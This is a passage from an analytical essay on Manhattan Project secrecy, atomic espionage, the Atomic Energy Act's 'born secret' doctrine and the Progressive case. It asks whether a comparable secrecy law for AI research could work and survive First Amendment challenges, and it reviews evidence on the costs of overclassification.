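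This story comes from a man who enjoyed telling good stories, and Quist is more cautious, writing that an accident "allegedly" almost occurred. He cites the chemist Harold Urey, who told the Senate in 1945 that Y-12's staff learned of the problem only because a Los Alamos scientist happened to visit before they had made any highly enriched solutions. But J. M. Googin told Quist in 1988 that the plant's staff already knew about the danger and had designed the equipment accordingly. Googin said that the visitor recommended a larger safety margin, that the plant adopted it, and that later measurements showed the original equipment would have been safe.

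Urey testified much closer to the events, but Googin's account includes technical detail that Urey's lacks. They may have been describing different people. The engineers who designed the equipment could have known about the danger while the workers moving containers, and the officers supervising them, did not. So the claim that secrecy nearly caused a disaster remains unproven. But even in the account most favorable to the Army, Y-12 got its larger safety margin because someone from another compartment happened to visit, and the scientists best able to check the design had not been checking it.

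### What reached Moscow

None of these rules stopped the Soviet Union, then an ally, from learning how to build the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, was already a Soviet source when he arrived at Los Alamos with the British mission in August 1944. By October 1945 he had given the Soviets a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos, independently gave them information on the same design, and the machinist David Greenglass passed on details of its explosive components. By a Soviet estimate, atomic espionage yielded 10,000 typewritten pages in total.

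All three spies worked at the site where Oppenheimer had relaxed the rules. The stricter compartments Groves wanted would probably have narrowed what each of them could report. But Fuchs and Hall worked on the plutonium bomb's design, and Greenglass on its parts, so they needed much of what they betrayed to do their jobs, and a need-to-know rule offers little protection against spies in that position.

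Historians often estimate that spying sped up the first Soviet test, in August 1949, by one to two years. Ord reports that range but warns that nobody can be sure. Richard Rhodes, whose histories Ord relies on, favours two years, mainly because the Soviets learned from spies in March 1943 that reactors could make plutonium for a bomb, which they would otherwise have learned in August 1945. A shortage of uranium also slowed the Soviets. The head of their programme thought that uranium captured in Germany had saved about a year on their first plutonium reactor, which is close to the lower estimate for all the spying together.

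Ord argues from this history that even if an AI developer raised its security to the level of Los Alamos, its key ideas would still leak roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. He therefore thinks safety research has to proceed alongside the rest of development, rather than be left until just before powerful AI is finished, when rivals would be close behind and leave almost no time for it. This also counts against relying on a protected lead to make time for a pause, as Aschenbrenner hopes to.

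Ord concedes that only the Soviets spied this successfully and that they could recruit from a large pool of communist sympathizers in the West, though he expects spying to keep working for those who try it. But even when an idea leaks quickly, the lead it supports can last for years if using the idea takes mines, reactors and factories. The Soviets had the idea of the plutonium bomb more than six years before they tested one. Ord's range is an estimate of how fast methods might leak from an AI company, but how soon a rival could catch up depends on what else the rival needs.

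### Groves's forecast and the war plans

Secrecy gave Groves unusual influence over US policy after the war. He told officials that the United States would keep its monopoly on the bomb for a long time. President Truman believed this in early 1946, and Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace his belief directly to Groves. Groves based the forecast largely on uranium. He was buying up the world's supply with the British, and in December 1945 he claimed that their joint trust controlled 97 per cent of the world's output. He treated the purchases as a state secret, so people who heard the forecast could not examine his reason for it.

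Bush, Szilard and James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's senior administrators, disagreed with Groves and thought the Soviet Union could find enough good ore to build a bomb relatively quickly. Zaidi and Dafoe write that secrecy rules stifled all three in late 1944 and early 1945. When others challenged Groves, he could answer that they lacked the facts. The Soviet government had learned in February 1945, probably from the British diplomat Donald Maclean, that the Americans and British were cornering the uranium market. Soviet officials could therefore examine the main premise of Groves's forecast, which was hidden from most of Congress. The premise was weak, because low-grade uranium ore is too common for anyone to have controlled the supply for long.

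Truman still heard at least part of the other side. In September 1945 Bush wrote to him that the country couldn't keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists, and that Russia would gain more than the United States from a closed system combined with espionage. Truman preferred Groves's forecast, perhaps because it was more welcome. He had no process in which people with access to the same evidence argued about it in front of him, though such a debate might not have changed his mind.

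Secrecy did its clearest damage inside the armed forces. In January 1946 military planners chose 17 Soviet cities as targets and calculated that the Air Corps would need 98 atomic bombs to attack them and another 98 in reserve. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. The planners were stating a requirement and may not have believed that the bombs already existed, but they had little idea of the real stockpile. The bases they meant to use had no facilities for loading or storing atomic weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff complained officially that Groves was withholding intelligence from them. Hiding how small the stockpile was might have helped to deter the Soviet Union, but officers planning an atomic war needed to know its size.

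The public had even less information and made the opposite mistake from Groves. In October 1947, almost two years before Russia's first test, about 60 per cent of Americans surveyed thought that Russia was already producing atomic bombs in quantity.

### The Smyth Report

The project ended with a deliberate disclosure. Groves expected his scientists to scatter after the war and talk, so he commissioned the physicist Henry Smyth to write an official account of what they could discuss. The Army released it on August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It described how the project had separated uranium, built reactors and made plutonium. It left out implosion, the method of detonating the plutonium bomb, and certain other technical details, and anyone who revealed these could expect prosecution. Smyth argued in his preface that citizens would have to decide what to do about the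 bomb and needed information to decide well.

Groves's idea of publishing the Smyth Report was sensible, because scientists can follow published limits on what they may say more easily than a general instruction to be careful. The report also gave the public real information to discuss. Ord thinks it would have greatly helped many countries' programmes but was of relatively little use to the Soviets, because it mainly confirmed what their spies had told them.

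However, the line between public and secret information was hard to maintain. The report's first release included a sentence on reactor poisoning, the build-up of a by-product that absorbs neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The Army cut the sentence from the next version, but Soviet readers compared the two texts line by line and learned from the deletion that the subject was important. In the autumn of 1945, nine American physicists at the University of Pennsylvania held seminars on the report and, without help from spies, extrapolated from it as far as their own knowledge allowed, according to Physics Today (2012). By early 1946 they had compiled their notes into a book manuscript.

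The scientists' own secrecy ended roughly as Breit had promised. In 1946, *Physical Review* published the papers it had held back, after physicists debated the timing in letters that APS News (2024) describes. Wellerstein says the people who built the earlier secrecy systems, and even the military planners, expected most of the secrecy to end soon after the war. Instead, Congress made it permanent in the Atomic Energy Act.

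### Where AI differs

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI and argued that the differences can be as instructive as the similarities. Several of those differences are directly relevant to secrecy.

A physicist who disliked the Manhattan Project's rules could leave, but no rival American company could hire him to do the same work. AI researchers move between competing companies, and Zaidi and Dafoe expect the private sector to keep advancing the science whatever governments do. A government could impose Groves's rules on one national project, but researchers at other companies and in other countries would continue their work without being bound by them.

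The bomb was slow to copy because enriching uranium required expensive plants. About 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's money went to Oak Ridge, mostly for those plants, and only about 8 per cent went to scientific work. A spy could steal the science but not the plants. Computer chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but a company that already has a large data centre could try a stolen training method almost at once. Model weights have no good counterpart in 1945, because a spy who copies them has a working model, and nothing a spy could copy then was a working bomb. The comparison with the bomb therefore understates the case for guarding weights and makes secrecy about methods look more durable than it is likely to be.

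The project also had nothing to sell, so it could hide the fact that a bomb was possible until the Army dropped one. This was probably its most valuable secret. An AI company reveals the equivalent secret when it starts selling a model, as OpenAI did with o1. Customers also come to depend on these products, so the people who handle the technology without knowing its hazards may be hospital staff or programmers at another firm. There are too many of them to brief in person, as Feynman did for workers on the project.

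## How would a "born secret" law for AI work, and would it survive in court?

According to Quist, the first draft of the Atomic Energy Act restricted only "related technical information" and let anyone share "basic scientific information". Senator Brien McMahon introduced it on December 20, 1945, after physicists from Chicago and Oak Ridge had turned strongly against a War Department bill that they thought gave the military too much control and imposed too much secrecy. By the time the Act became law on August 1, 1946, the distinction between technical and basic scientific information had disappeared, and the secrecy rules covered nearly everything about atomic energy.

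### How an open bill became a secrecy law

This was partly because nobody could say where basic science ended. McMahon's draft treated results as basic and the techniques for achieving them as technical, but a witness told senators in January 1946 that in his experience the two ran into one another "in indescribable confusion".

The other reason was a spy scandal. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected in September 1945 with papers showing that Soviet agents were collecting atomic information. Senators were still working on the bill in February 1946, when an American broadcaster broke the story and Canada began detaining suspects. Many in Congress already worried that the Espionage Act of 1917 was too weak to protect atomic information, and Quist writes that the news reinforced that worry. The scandal was an odd reason to restrict what outsiders could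 publish, since the main atomic spy in the Canadian case, the British physicist Alan Nunn May, had worked inside the secret programme.

The Act defined Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the making or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, and the use of that material to generate power. The only exception was data that the new Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, decided it could publish "without adversely affecting the common defense and security". Under section 10, a person who passed on Restricted Data with reason to believe it would injure the United States or give any foreign nation an advantage faced up to 10 years in prison. The maximum rose to 20 years if the person intended either result, and a jury could recommend life imprisonment or death if the person intended to injure the United States.

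Scientists outside the programme had to guess what this covered, because "all data concerning" a subject includes even minor details. The words were broad enough to cover the Pennsylvania physicists' book based on the Smyth Report. In March 1950 the Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed the printing plates and 3,000 copies it had already printed. Its publisher, Gerard Piel, complained that nobody could teach physics and comply strictly with the Commission's policies. James Newman and Byron Miller, who had helped draft McMahon's bill, compared the final Act to a tribe walling up its image of the god of war in case someone copied it.

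Congress rewrote the Act in 1954, mainly because American companies wanted to build reactors and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries. The definition barely changed, except that it now mentioned weapon design as well as manufacture and use. The test for release became easier to meet. The Commission could now publish data if doing so posed no "undue risk", and it had to keep reviewing what it still held. It released a great deal over the next two decades, but new nuclear information remained born secret.

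### The one time the government went to court

Private parties have usually done what the government asked. In the 1960s, four companies gave up their own research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, at the Commission's request. Quist knows of only one lawsuit against a private party who refused to keep Restricted Data secret, the *Progressive* case of 1979.

Howard Morland, a freelance writer and anti-nuclear campaigner, interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees, pieced together an explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works, and wrote it up for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine. Officials offered to rewrite the article without the Restricted Data, but the magazine formally refused, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. On March 9 Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, temporarily blocked publication. Later that month he proposed that the two sides meet a panel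 of mediators. When this last plea for voluntary censorship failed, he issued a longer-lasting preliminary injunction, according to a press report from the time, *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*.

The magazine's lawyers argued that Morland had used only public information and that other countries already had it or could get it. The government replied that he was the first to put certain ideas together. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) sided with the government. He found ideas in the article that were vital to the bomb's operation and that he could not find in public sources. He gave weight to an affidavit from Bethe, whose 1950 article the defence was citing as evidence of what the public already knew.

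Warren thought the article might let a medium-sized country move faster by avoiding dead ends, though he did not think it would let anyone build a bomb at home. As an example, he described a French team in the late 1930s whose equation for a chain reaction did not fully account for neutrons from one fission causing further fissions. No nuclear physicist noticed the oversight for about a year.

Warren then had to explain why the Pentagon Papers case of 1971 did not decide the matter. There the Supreme Court had refused to stop two newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. He answered that the history described events at least three years old, that the government had shown little harm beyond possible embarrassment, and, most importantly, that Congress had never passed a law specifically forbidding its publication, as it had for Restricted Data.

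His main argument was that the two mistakes he could make carried unequal risks, which he called a "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that error, whereas nobody could undo a nuclear war that he might help to bring about by wrongly allowing publication.

Warren said the government had shown "grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm", which met a test that two justices had proposed in the Pentagon Papers case. But the harm he described was neither direct nor immediate, because a country with the article would still have needed years, a large industry and skilled scientists to build a bomb. He let the size of the possible disaster make up for how remote it was. A judge who believed that advanced AI might kill everyone could use the same argument to suppress almost any paper that made AI more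 capable.

No higher court reviewed the decision. While the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter containing essentially the same information. The government abandoned the case, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records the dismissal of the appeal on October 1. According to Parker's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* (2009), *The Progressive* published the article in November. Parker considers Warren's opinion a continuing precedent for classification cases, but other courts don't have to follow it. Nobody knows whether the Supreme Court would accept that private citizens can create information they have no right to publish.

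### What the existing Act could do to an AI model

Like Morland, an AI model can combine scattered public facts into something no single source contains. Zhang and Henderson think that a company whose model explained how to build a nuclear weapon could well be liable for communicating Restricted Data, even if the model had learned only from public sources. The Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena the company to examine the model's answers. The Attorney General could ask a court to block a release, since the Act allows injunctions against anyone who "is about to" break it.

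Prosecutors would also have to show that the company had reason to believe the information would do harm. Zhang and Henderson note that Warren treated this as more or less settled once the government had shown that the article was dangerous. AI companies have made this easier to prove by warning about the dangers of their own products, since prosecutors might use those warnings as evidence against them. Anthropic, for instance, wrote in October 2024 that it was substantially closer to models posing real nuclear, chemical and biological risks.

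Much of this analysis depends on Warren's decision. A model that repeats declassified physics reveals nothing restricted, but a company without cleared staff can't tell which answers go beyond declassified material. Zhang and Henderson want the government to tell developers, including small ones, how to test for such answers and at what point a model becomes a legal problem. They also wonder whether restricting information makes sense if ordinary people have models that can reconstruct the secrets. In that case, they would focus on the steps between knowing how to build a weapon and having one.

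They also point out that the Atomic Energy Act has no clause preserving state laws, so it may prevent states from regulating the same risk. Their example is a 2024 California bill, later vetoed, that would have made developers liable if their models helped cause mass casualties. A federal secrecy law for AI with the same omission could displace state laws that require companies to publish safety information.

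### Drafting a version for AI

If Congress kept the structure of the 1954 definition but applied it to AI, the new category might cover all data concerning the design or training of advanced AI models, methods that make them cheaper or more capable, and their use to create weapons of mass destruction, except data that an agency has released.

**Subject matter.** The word "advanced" would be hard to define because, unlike plutonium, the most advanced AI changes from year to year. Congress could define the term by the computing power used in training, but a method that cuts this to a third would let a developer build an equally capable model below the threshold. The research the law was meant to control would keep producing such methods.

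Authors would need someone to tell them whether their work fits the definition. The Energy Department's leaders can personally make that decision for privately created nuclear data because such cases are rare, but AI researchers publish tens of thousands of papers a year. An agency would need a large staff who understood frontier methods, and most people with that knowledge work for the companies it would supervise.

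The Atomic Energy Act punishes people for disclosures that they have reason to believe will give any foreign nation an advantage. An author who publishes a useful AI method always has reason to believe this, because foreign companies read the same papers. A fair law would need a narrower offence, such as knowingly publishing something that an official had told the author in writing to withhold. But then the information would no longer be born secret in practice, since nobody could be punished for publishing it before an official acted.

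**Release.** Knowledge of how to make a nuclear weapon stays dangerous for decades, but a training method may be out of date within two years. Secrecy under an AI law would therefore need an expiry date, perhaps one that officials could renew, and a right of appeal to someone outside the agency. The law would also have to specify whether a release is final. For decades officials thought they could not reclassify Restricted Data once they had released it. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974 they came to regret some releases, and in 1981 Congress let the Energy Department control certain declassified information again.

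### Three papers under the new law

The first paper is the researcher's method for training a frontier model at a third of the usual cost. The definition covers it, as its drafters would intend, but it is hard to decide how small a saving the law should cover. Ten methods that each save 10 per cent would together reduce the cost to about 35 per cent of the usual figure (0.9 to the tenth power), which is almost as good as hers. If the law covered only savings above 20 per cent, researchers could publish all ten. If it had no minimum, a programmer who made a company's training code slightly faster would be creating a state secret. The researcher may not know whether the law covers her method, because methods that work on small models often fail on large ones, and she may lack the computing power to test hers at that scale.

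Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, wrote the second paper. They set out to detect when a model is being deceptive and found that their measurements also show which training examples teach it nothing. Skipping those examples cuts the cost of training by a fifth. The definition, read literally, covers the whole paper, including the part on deception. Congress could exempt AI safety research, but then any team working on cheaper training could describe its work as safety research. Congress could instead restrict only the pages on training, but a competent reader could probably work out what they say from the measurements.

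The interpretability team might also publish its paper without noticing the training benefit. If someone else discovered that benefit a year later, the paper would have been secret from the start, even though thousands of people already had copies. Nuclear officials faced a similar problem with new ways of separating isotopes. They let that research stay open until it shows a "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities of material, so Quist remarks that it becomes classified at "adolescence". A similar rule would suit the team better than a born-secret rule, but it would also give the team a reason not to look for uses in training.

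In the third paper, biologists present several hundred questions that test whether a model knows how to make a pathogen more dangerous, together with the answers and the scores of ten commercial models. A law about training methods would not cover this paper. The clause on weapons would, but it would treat every part alike. The answers are clearly hazardous, and the questions may reveal what an attacker should study. The scores contain no instructions, though an attacker could use them to choose a model. It is probably sensible to withhold the answers and some of the questions and to publish the scores, perhaps after the companies have had time to fix their models. Someone has to make that judgement for each test, but a born-secret law would replace it with a definition.

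### What the courts would ask

The fullest legal analysis is *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), written by two people who favour restricting dangerous AI, one of whom works at MIRI. They conclude that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, would cover academic AI research and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. A secrecy label alone restrains nobody, but if the government tried to stop a researcher from publishing, they think a court would treat the order as a "classic" prior restraint, which judges presume to be unconstitutional.

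To overcome that presumption, the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 it could point to a weapon with known effects. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. The government could now cite the break-in at Hugging Face, but it would have to connect such an incident to a particular paper. To suppress the researcher's training method, it would have to argue that a rival would use the method to build a model that somebody would later misuse or lose control of. Courts would probably reject an argument that depends on so many guesses, unless they adopted Warren's disparity of risk. The government could much more easily suppress step-by-step instructions for making a pathogen.

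Mark and Scher think model weights have less protection than research, because people express ideas to one another in papers and readable training code, not in billions of numbers. Their argument draws on *Bernstein*, an encryption case that shows how unsettled the law of software is.

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish it, along with a mathematical paper explaining it and its source code (the text of a program as people write it). US rules classed encryption as a weapon. They required him to submit his ideas for review, register as an arms dealer and get a licence, according to *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* by the EFF, the digital-rights group that supported him. He sued, and in 1996 a district judge accepted that source code is speech.

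On May 6, 1999, a majority of a three-judge appeals panel ruled for him. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas "in much the same way that mathematicians use equations", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*. She found the licensing system unconstitutional. She wrote that any such system may delay publication only for a short, fixed time and must allow a quick appeal in which the censor has to prove that suppression is needed.

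That victory lasted less than five months. On September 30 Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, ordered a larger panel to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. In January 2000 the government relaxed its encryption rules, and the larger panel never decided the question. The appeal judges had left open whether object code, the form of a program that machines run, is protected, but Mark and Scher, who compare weights with object code, say the judges refused to protect it. The comparison may still persuade a court, but *Bernstein* provides no precedent for it.

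Later cases have mostly favoured the government where it restricted what software does. Mark and Scher cite rulings on files for printing guns and on exported software for simulating reactors. In 2000, however, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, though it told judges to consider the code's function as well. Weights are almost entirely functional, so the legal and security cases for restricting them are both probably stronger than those for restricting papers.

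This is why Mark and Scher expect fewer constitutional problems with licensing the release of models than with requiring research to be kept secret. A licensing system can include the safeguards that Fletcher demanded. Mark and Scher also point to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop an organization from training designated terrorist groups in conflict resolution and other subjects. The government did not have to prove that the groups were about to attack anyone, so the standard was much easier to meet than the one for stopping a publication.

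### Why Congress would have to act

Even if a rule classifying private AI research were constitutional, it would need a legal basis, and Mark and Scher find none in existing law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' own readings of their powers. The most likely substitute is the Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used in a 2023 order on AI. But Congress wrote that law to secure supplies for defence, and using it to suppress research would go far beyond that purpose.

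A new agency would also be slow. An important rule normally goes through a White House review of up to 90 days, 30 to 60 days of public comment and a second review of up to 90 days. With full-length reviews, that takes seven or eight months, not counting the time to write the rule, and the agency would have to repeat the process whenever new training methods fell outside the definition. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from most of these steps. That would help it keep up, but it would also remove outside scientists' chance to point out that a definition covers their work by mistake.

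The government might get much of what it wanted without winning in court. Warren's orders kept Morland's article out of print for about six months, and *Scientific American* and the centrifuge companies complied without any order. If rivals can often rediscover an AI method within months, a temporary injunction would last for most of the secret's useful life. Prosecuting people afterwards is harder, because a trial may force the government to reveal more secrets. Mark and Scher describe Ben-Ami Kadish, an American arrested in 2008 for passing documents to Israel. Some of the documents contained restricted nuclear data, but prosecutors charged him with espionage rather than under the Atomic Energy Act.

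### Did secrecy slow the spread of the bomb?

People who favour a born-secret law for AI can point out that nuclear weapons have spread slowly. Mark and Scher observe that only nine states have them, that nobody has used one in war since 1945, and that no terrorist group is publicly known to have obtained one. They suggest that born secrecy may have contributed. Warren made a similar argument in 1979, more than a quarter of a century after the first American hydrogen bomb test, when only five countries had the weapon.

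Control of nuclear materials would explain the same record. Groves testified in November 1945 that the hardest part of the Manhattan Project had been obtaining the uranium or plutonium, not building the bomb from it. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information. Nobody built his bomb, and without plutonium he could not have built it even with a perfect design.

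The *Progressive* case offers a rough test of the two explanations. If secrecy about design had been the main barrier, hydrogen bombs should have spread faster after November 1979, when anyone could buy Morland's article. The next country to announce that it had tested one was India, in 1998, and many outside experts doubt that the device fully worked. This counts against Warren's fear that the article would speed up a country's progress towards the bomb. It doesn't prove that the secret was worthless, because Morland left out a great deal of engineering, and treaties and American security guarantees gave many countries reasons not to try.

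There is a stronger case for secrecy about how to make the materials. Quist writes that some data released between 1955 and 1978 helped other countries towards nuclear weapons more than officials had expected. The United States was also exporting reactors in those years, so it is hard to separate the effects of the information and the equipment. The clearest case is Pakistan, whose programme used centrifuge designs that the metallurgist A. Q. Khan took from a European enrichment project in the 1970s. Those designs mattered because they helped Pakistan produce enriched uranium that it could not buy.

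This is the best comparison for supporters of AI secrecy. A cheaper training method resembles a centrifuge design because it reduces a country's need for something other governments can withhold, in this case advanced computer chips. But even with Khan's designs, Pakistan needed years of work with special metals and precision machinery, and suppliers could watch for those purchases. A company with a data centre could adopt a better training method without making any purchase that would reveal it.

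## What does excessive secrecy cost, and how has it been measured?

Keeping information secret costs money even when the secrecy is unnecessary. For more than twenty years, the US government published estimates of this cost and counts of how often officials classified something. The figures come from a long-established system with written rules and trained staff, so they give some idea of what to expect if the government classified much more AI research. But they measure the size of the system far better than they measure what the country loses when officials keep too much secret.

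### What the government counted, and why it stopped

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, supervises classification across the government. According to ISOO's *2017 Report to the President*, agencies spent $18.39 billion on classification in fiscal year 2017, 9 per cent more than the year before, and contractors spent another $1.49 billion. Of the agencies' spending, $6.59 billion went to computer systems for classified information and about $103 million, or 0.6 per cent, went to declassification.

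Agencies and contractors together spent $9.85 billion on secrecy in 2008, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2009). By 2017 the combined figure had about doubled, to $19.88 billion. The National Archives said the 2007 total left out the CIA, the National Security Agency and three other intelligence agencies, which had classified their own cost estimates. If later totals included them, part of the increase came from counting more agencies.

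Even an accurate total would not measure the cost of overclassification. Guarding a vault costs about the same whether all the documents in it are dangerous or only half are, so releasing the harmless half would not halve the cost.

ISOO also counted classification decisions. FAS (2016) reports that officials made 258,633 original decisions, which create new secrets, in 2005 but only 53,425 in 2015. The number fell to 39,240 in 2016, according to the National Archives, then rose to 58,501 in 2017. That year, government employees and contractors also made about 49.4 million derivative decisions, which carry existing secrets into new documents. That is roughly 845 for every original decision, so limiting new secrets does little to limit the number of secret documents.

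These counts were never precise. Agencies reported only 15.6 million decisions of both kinds in 2004, according to ISOO's *Report to the President 2004*. Much of the later jump occurred because ISOO changed its guidance in 2009 to cover e-mail and other electronic documents. FAS noted that a State Department inspector general's report had cast doubt on that department's numbers.

In August 2019 ISOO's director, Mark Bradley, wrote in the office's *2018 Report to the President* that he had dropped the statistical summaries. He said his office had analysed what agencies sent and concluded that it needed more uniform and accurate methods. A year earlier ISOO had warned that nobody could audit or reconstruct the agencies' cost data. The new report was 12 pages long, down from 69 the year before. Unredacted's *ISOO’s FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019) lists the omissions, including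 costs, formal challenges and the number of pages reviewed for release.

Better figures have not replaced the old ones. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) gave neither a total cost nor a count of classification decisions, and it explained why cost data remain unreliable. Agencies said they had spent $1.5 billion on investigating people for security clearances in 2021, $714 million in 2022, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. ISOO could not tell whether spending had changed that much or agencies had changed their accounting. One agency claimed to have created hundreds of classified documents, but inspectors found that most were replies to e-mails or forwarded copies.

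| Measure | Latest official figure | Fiscal year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to government | $18.39 billion | 2017 |
| Cost to contractors | $1.49 billion | 2017 |
| Original decisions | 58,501 | 2017 |
| Derivative decisions | about 49.4 million | 2017 |
| Officials with authority to create new secrets | 1,661 | 2024 |
| Patent secrecy orders in effect | 6,471 | 2024 |

### How much of it should be public?

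Aftergood (2006), who followed government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, complained that ISOO's annual figures gave no way to assess overclassification. The percentages people usually quote come from officials' impressions. Rodney McDaniel, executive secretary of the National Security Council under President Reagan, thought only about 10 per cent of classification protected legitimate secrets. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told a House subcommittee that about half of classified information was overclassified, and ISOO's director at the time thought the share was higher. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said three quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been secret.

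These people had read a great deal of classified material and had little to gain by exaggerating. But none of them had drawn a random sample, and Kean read mostly about one subject, much of which the attacks had already made public.

Two commissions reached similar conclusions about excessive secrecy without measuring it. The commission led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan described secrecy in 1997 as a form of government regulation whose extent the public can't see. It wanted Congress to establish the classification system by statute and officials to weigh the public benefit of releasing information as well as the damage. The 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that the system encouraged overclassification and discouraged agencies from sharing what they knew. The Public Interest Declassification Board, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000, still treats the problem as chronic, but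 its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) doesn't quantify it as a percentage.

The few measurements that exist are hard to reconcile. In 2017 ISOO's inspectors examined 1,006 classified documents at 10 agencies, most of which ISOO knew or suspected marked documents badly, and found overclassification in only 40 of the documents, or 4 per cent. But the inspectors were mainly checking whether staff had followed the marking rules. If a guide tells staff to classify something harmless and they do, inspectors would probably find no error.

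Appeals give a very different result. A panel of officials from several agencies hears appeals from people whose requests for declassification have failed. In 2017 it ruled on 338 documents, releasing 58 per cent in full and 35 per cent in part, and upheld the agencies' decisions on only 7 per cent. However, people appeal when they expect to win, often over old documents, and a document that is harmless now may have deserved secrecy when it was written. The panel's record is good evidence that agencies keep secrets too long, but it can't show how many new secrets are unnecessary.

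People with clearances can also challenge a classification. They brought 721 formal challenges in 2017 and won at least a partial change in 58, or 8 per cent. Only three challenges came from the six largest intelligence agencies. Either staff there almost never saw a classification they doubted, or they saw no point in objecting.

The true share of secrets that are harmless is therefore unknown. The 4 per cent figure is probably too low, because it assumes the guides are correct, but no measurement so far confirms that the share is half or three quarters.

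### Why an honest official classifies too much

The 9/11 Commission thought that officials faced penalties for sharing too much, while nobody bore the long-term consequences of overclassification. A small calculation with hypothetical numbers illustrates how much this could matter.

Suppose an official thinks there is a probability *p* that releasing a document would do harm. If he classifies a harmless document, he bears a cost C_over, perhaps some extra paperwork. If he releases a harmful one, he bears a much larger cost C_under, perhaps his career. Classifying costs him (1 − *p*) × C_over on average and releasing costs him *p* × C_under, so he will classify whenever

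*p* > C_over / (C_over + C_under).

If C_under is 50 times C_over, his threshold is 1/51, or about 2 per cent. But other agencies, researchers and voters also lose something when he withholds a harmless document. If a harmful release harms the country only 5 times as much as a needless secret, the right threshold is 1/6, or about 17 per cent. He therefore overclassifies documents whose chance of causing harm is between 2 and 17 per cent. For example, he would classify a set of AI test results with a 5 per cent chance of helping an attacker, even though the country would be better off if he published it.

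How much overclassification this produces depends on how likely the documents are to cause harm. If their probabilities of harm are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, 15 per cent of what he classifies should be public. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 20 per cent, because most of the documents he handles are fairly harmless, the share is 82 per cent. The same incentive could therefore produce both a low rate in one office and the very high rates that some officials describe.

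The calculation can also favour secrecy. If release might contribute to a catastrophe, the country's C_under could be 1,000 times its C_over. The threshold would then be 0.1 per cent, and an official who classifies only at 2 per cent would release too much. Judge Warren reasoned in roughly this way about the hydrogen bomb article. The argument is sound for the few documents that could do such harm, but an official who applies it to every document about AI will classify nearly all of them.

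Agencies could narrow the gap by holding officials accountable for overclassification. Executive Order 13526 already requires agencies to assess staff on how they handle classified information, if that is a significant part of their job. In 2017 only 41 per cent of agencies told ISOO that all such staff had this in their performance plans, and even a good plan may reward staff more for storing documents securely than for leaving them unclassified.

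### What secrecy did to wartime inventors

The best causal evidence on how secrecy affects later research comes from economist Daniel Gross's study of patent secrecy orders in the Second World War, *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019). Officials imposed the orders on about 11,200 patent applications, mostly in areas important to the war such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and lifted nearly all of them together when the war ended.

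Because the orders ended together, a patent application filed in 1940 could have been secret for about five years, while one filed in 1945 was secret for only months. Economists use citations as a rough measure of follow-on invention because later patents cite the earlier ones they build on. *Fact of the Week* (2019), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, cites an early version of the study, which found that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15 per cent more citations than those filed in 1940. That comparison alone can't separate the effect of secrecy from other differences between the two years, including how quickly each year's technology went out of date.

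*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2023), the published study, also examines what companies did after receiving secrecy orders, comparing technology classes, the categories into which the Patent Office sorts inventions. These companies shifted their patenting away from the affected classes and towards others. Gross (2022), under the same title, traces the effect through at least 1960, some 15 years after the orders ended. Secrecy also restricted commercialization and impeded follow-on innovation.

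Demand for military technology fell after 1945, which could have led companies to leave the same fields even without secrecy orders. A company could also have kept inventing in a field but stopped applying for patents there, in which case less knowledge became public but the company itself lost little. Officials chose which inventions to restrict, so the restricted ones were probably more important than average and would normally have been cited more. A simple comparison with unrestricted patents would therefore tend to understate the harm.

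Gross also found that the orders appear to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, as intended. Whether this was worth the lost invention depends on what Germany and Japan would have done with the patents, which can't be determined from citations.

The 1940s orders are a fairly mild test of how secrecy could affect AI research, because they covered individual inventions during a war and officials later lifted them. Five years of secrecy could outlast the useful life of an AI training method. If AI companies responded as the wartime companies did, they might move research away from subjects the government restricted, possibly including work on making models safe.

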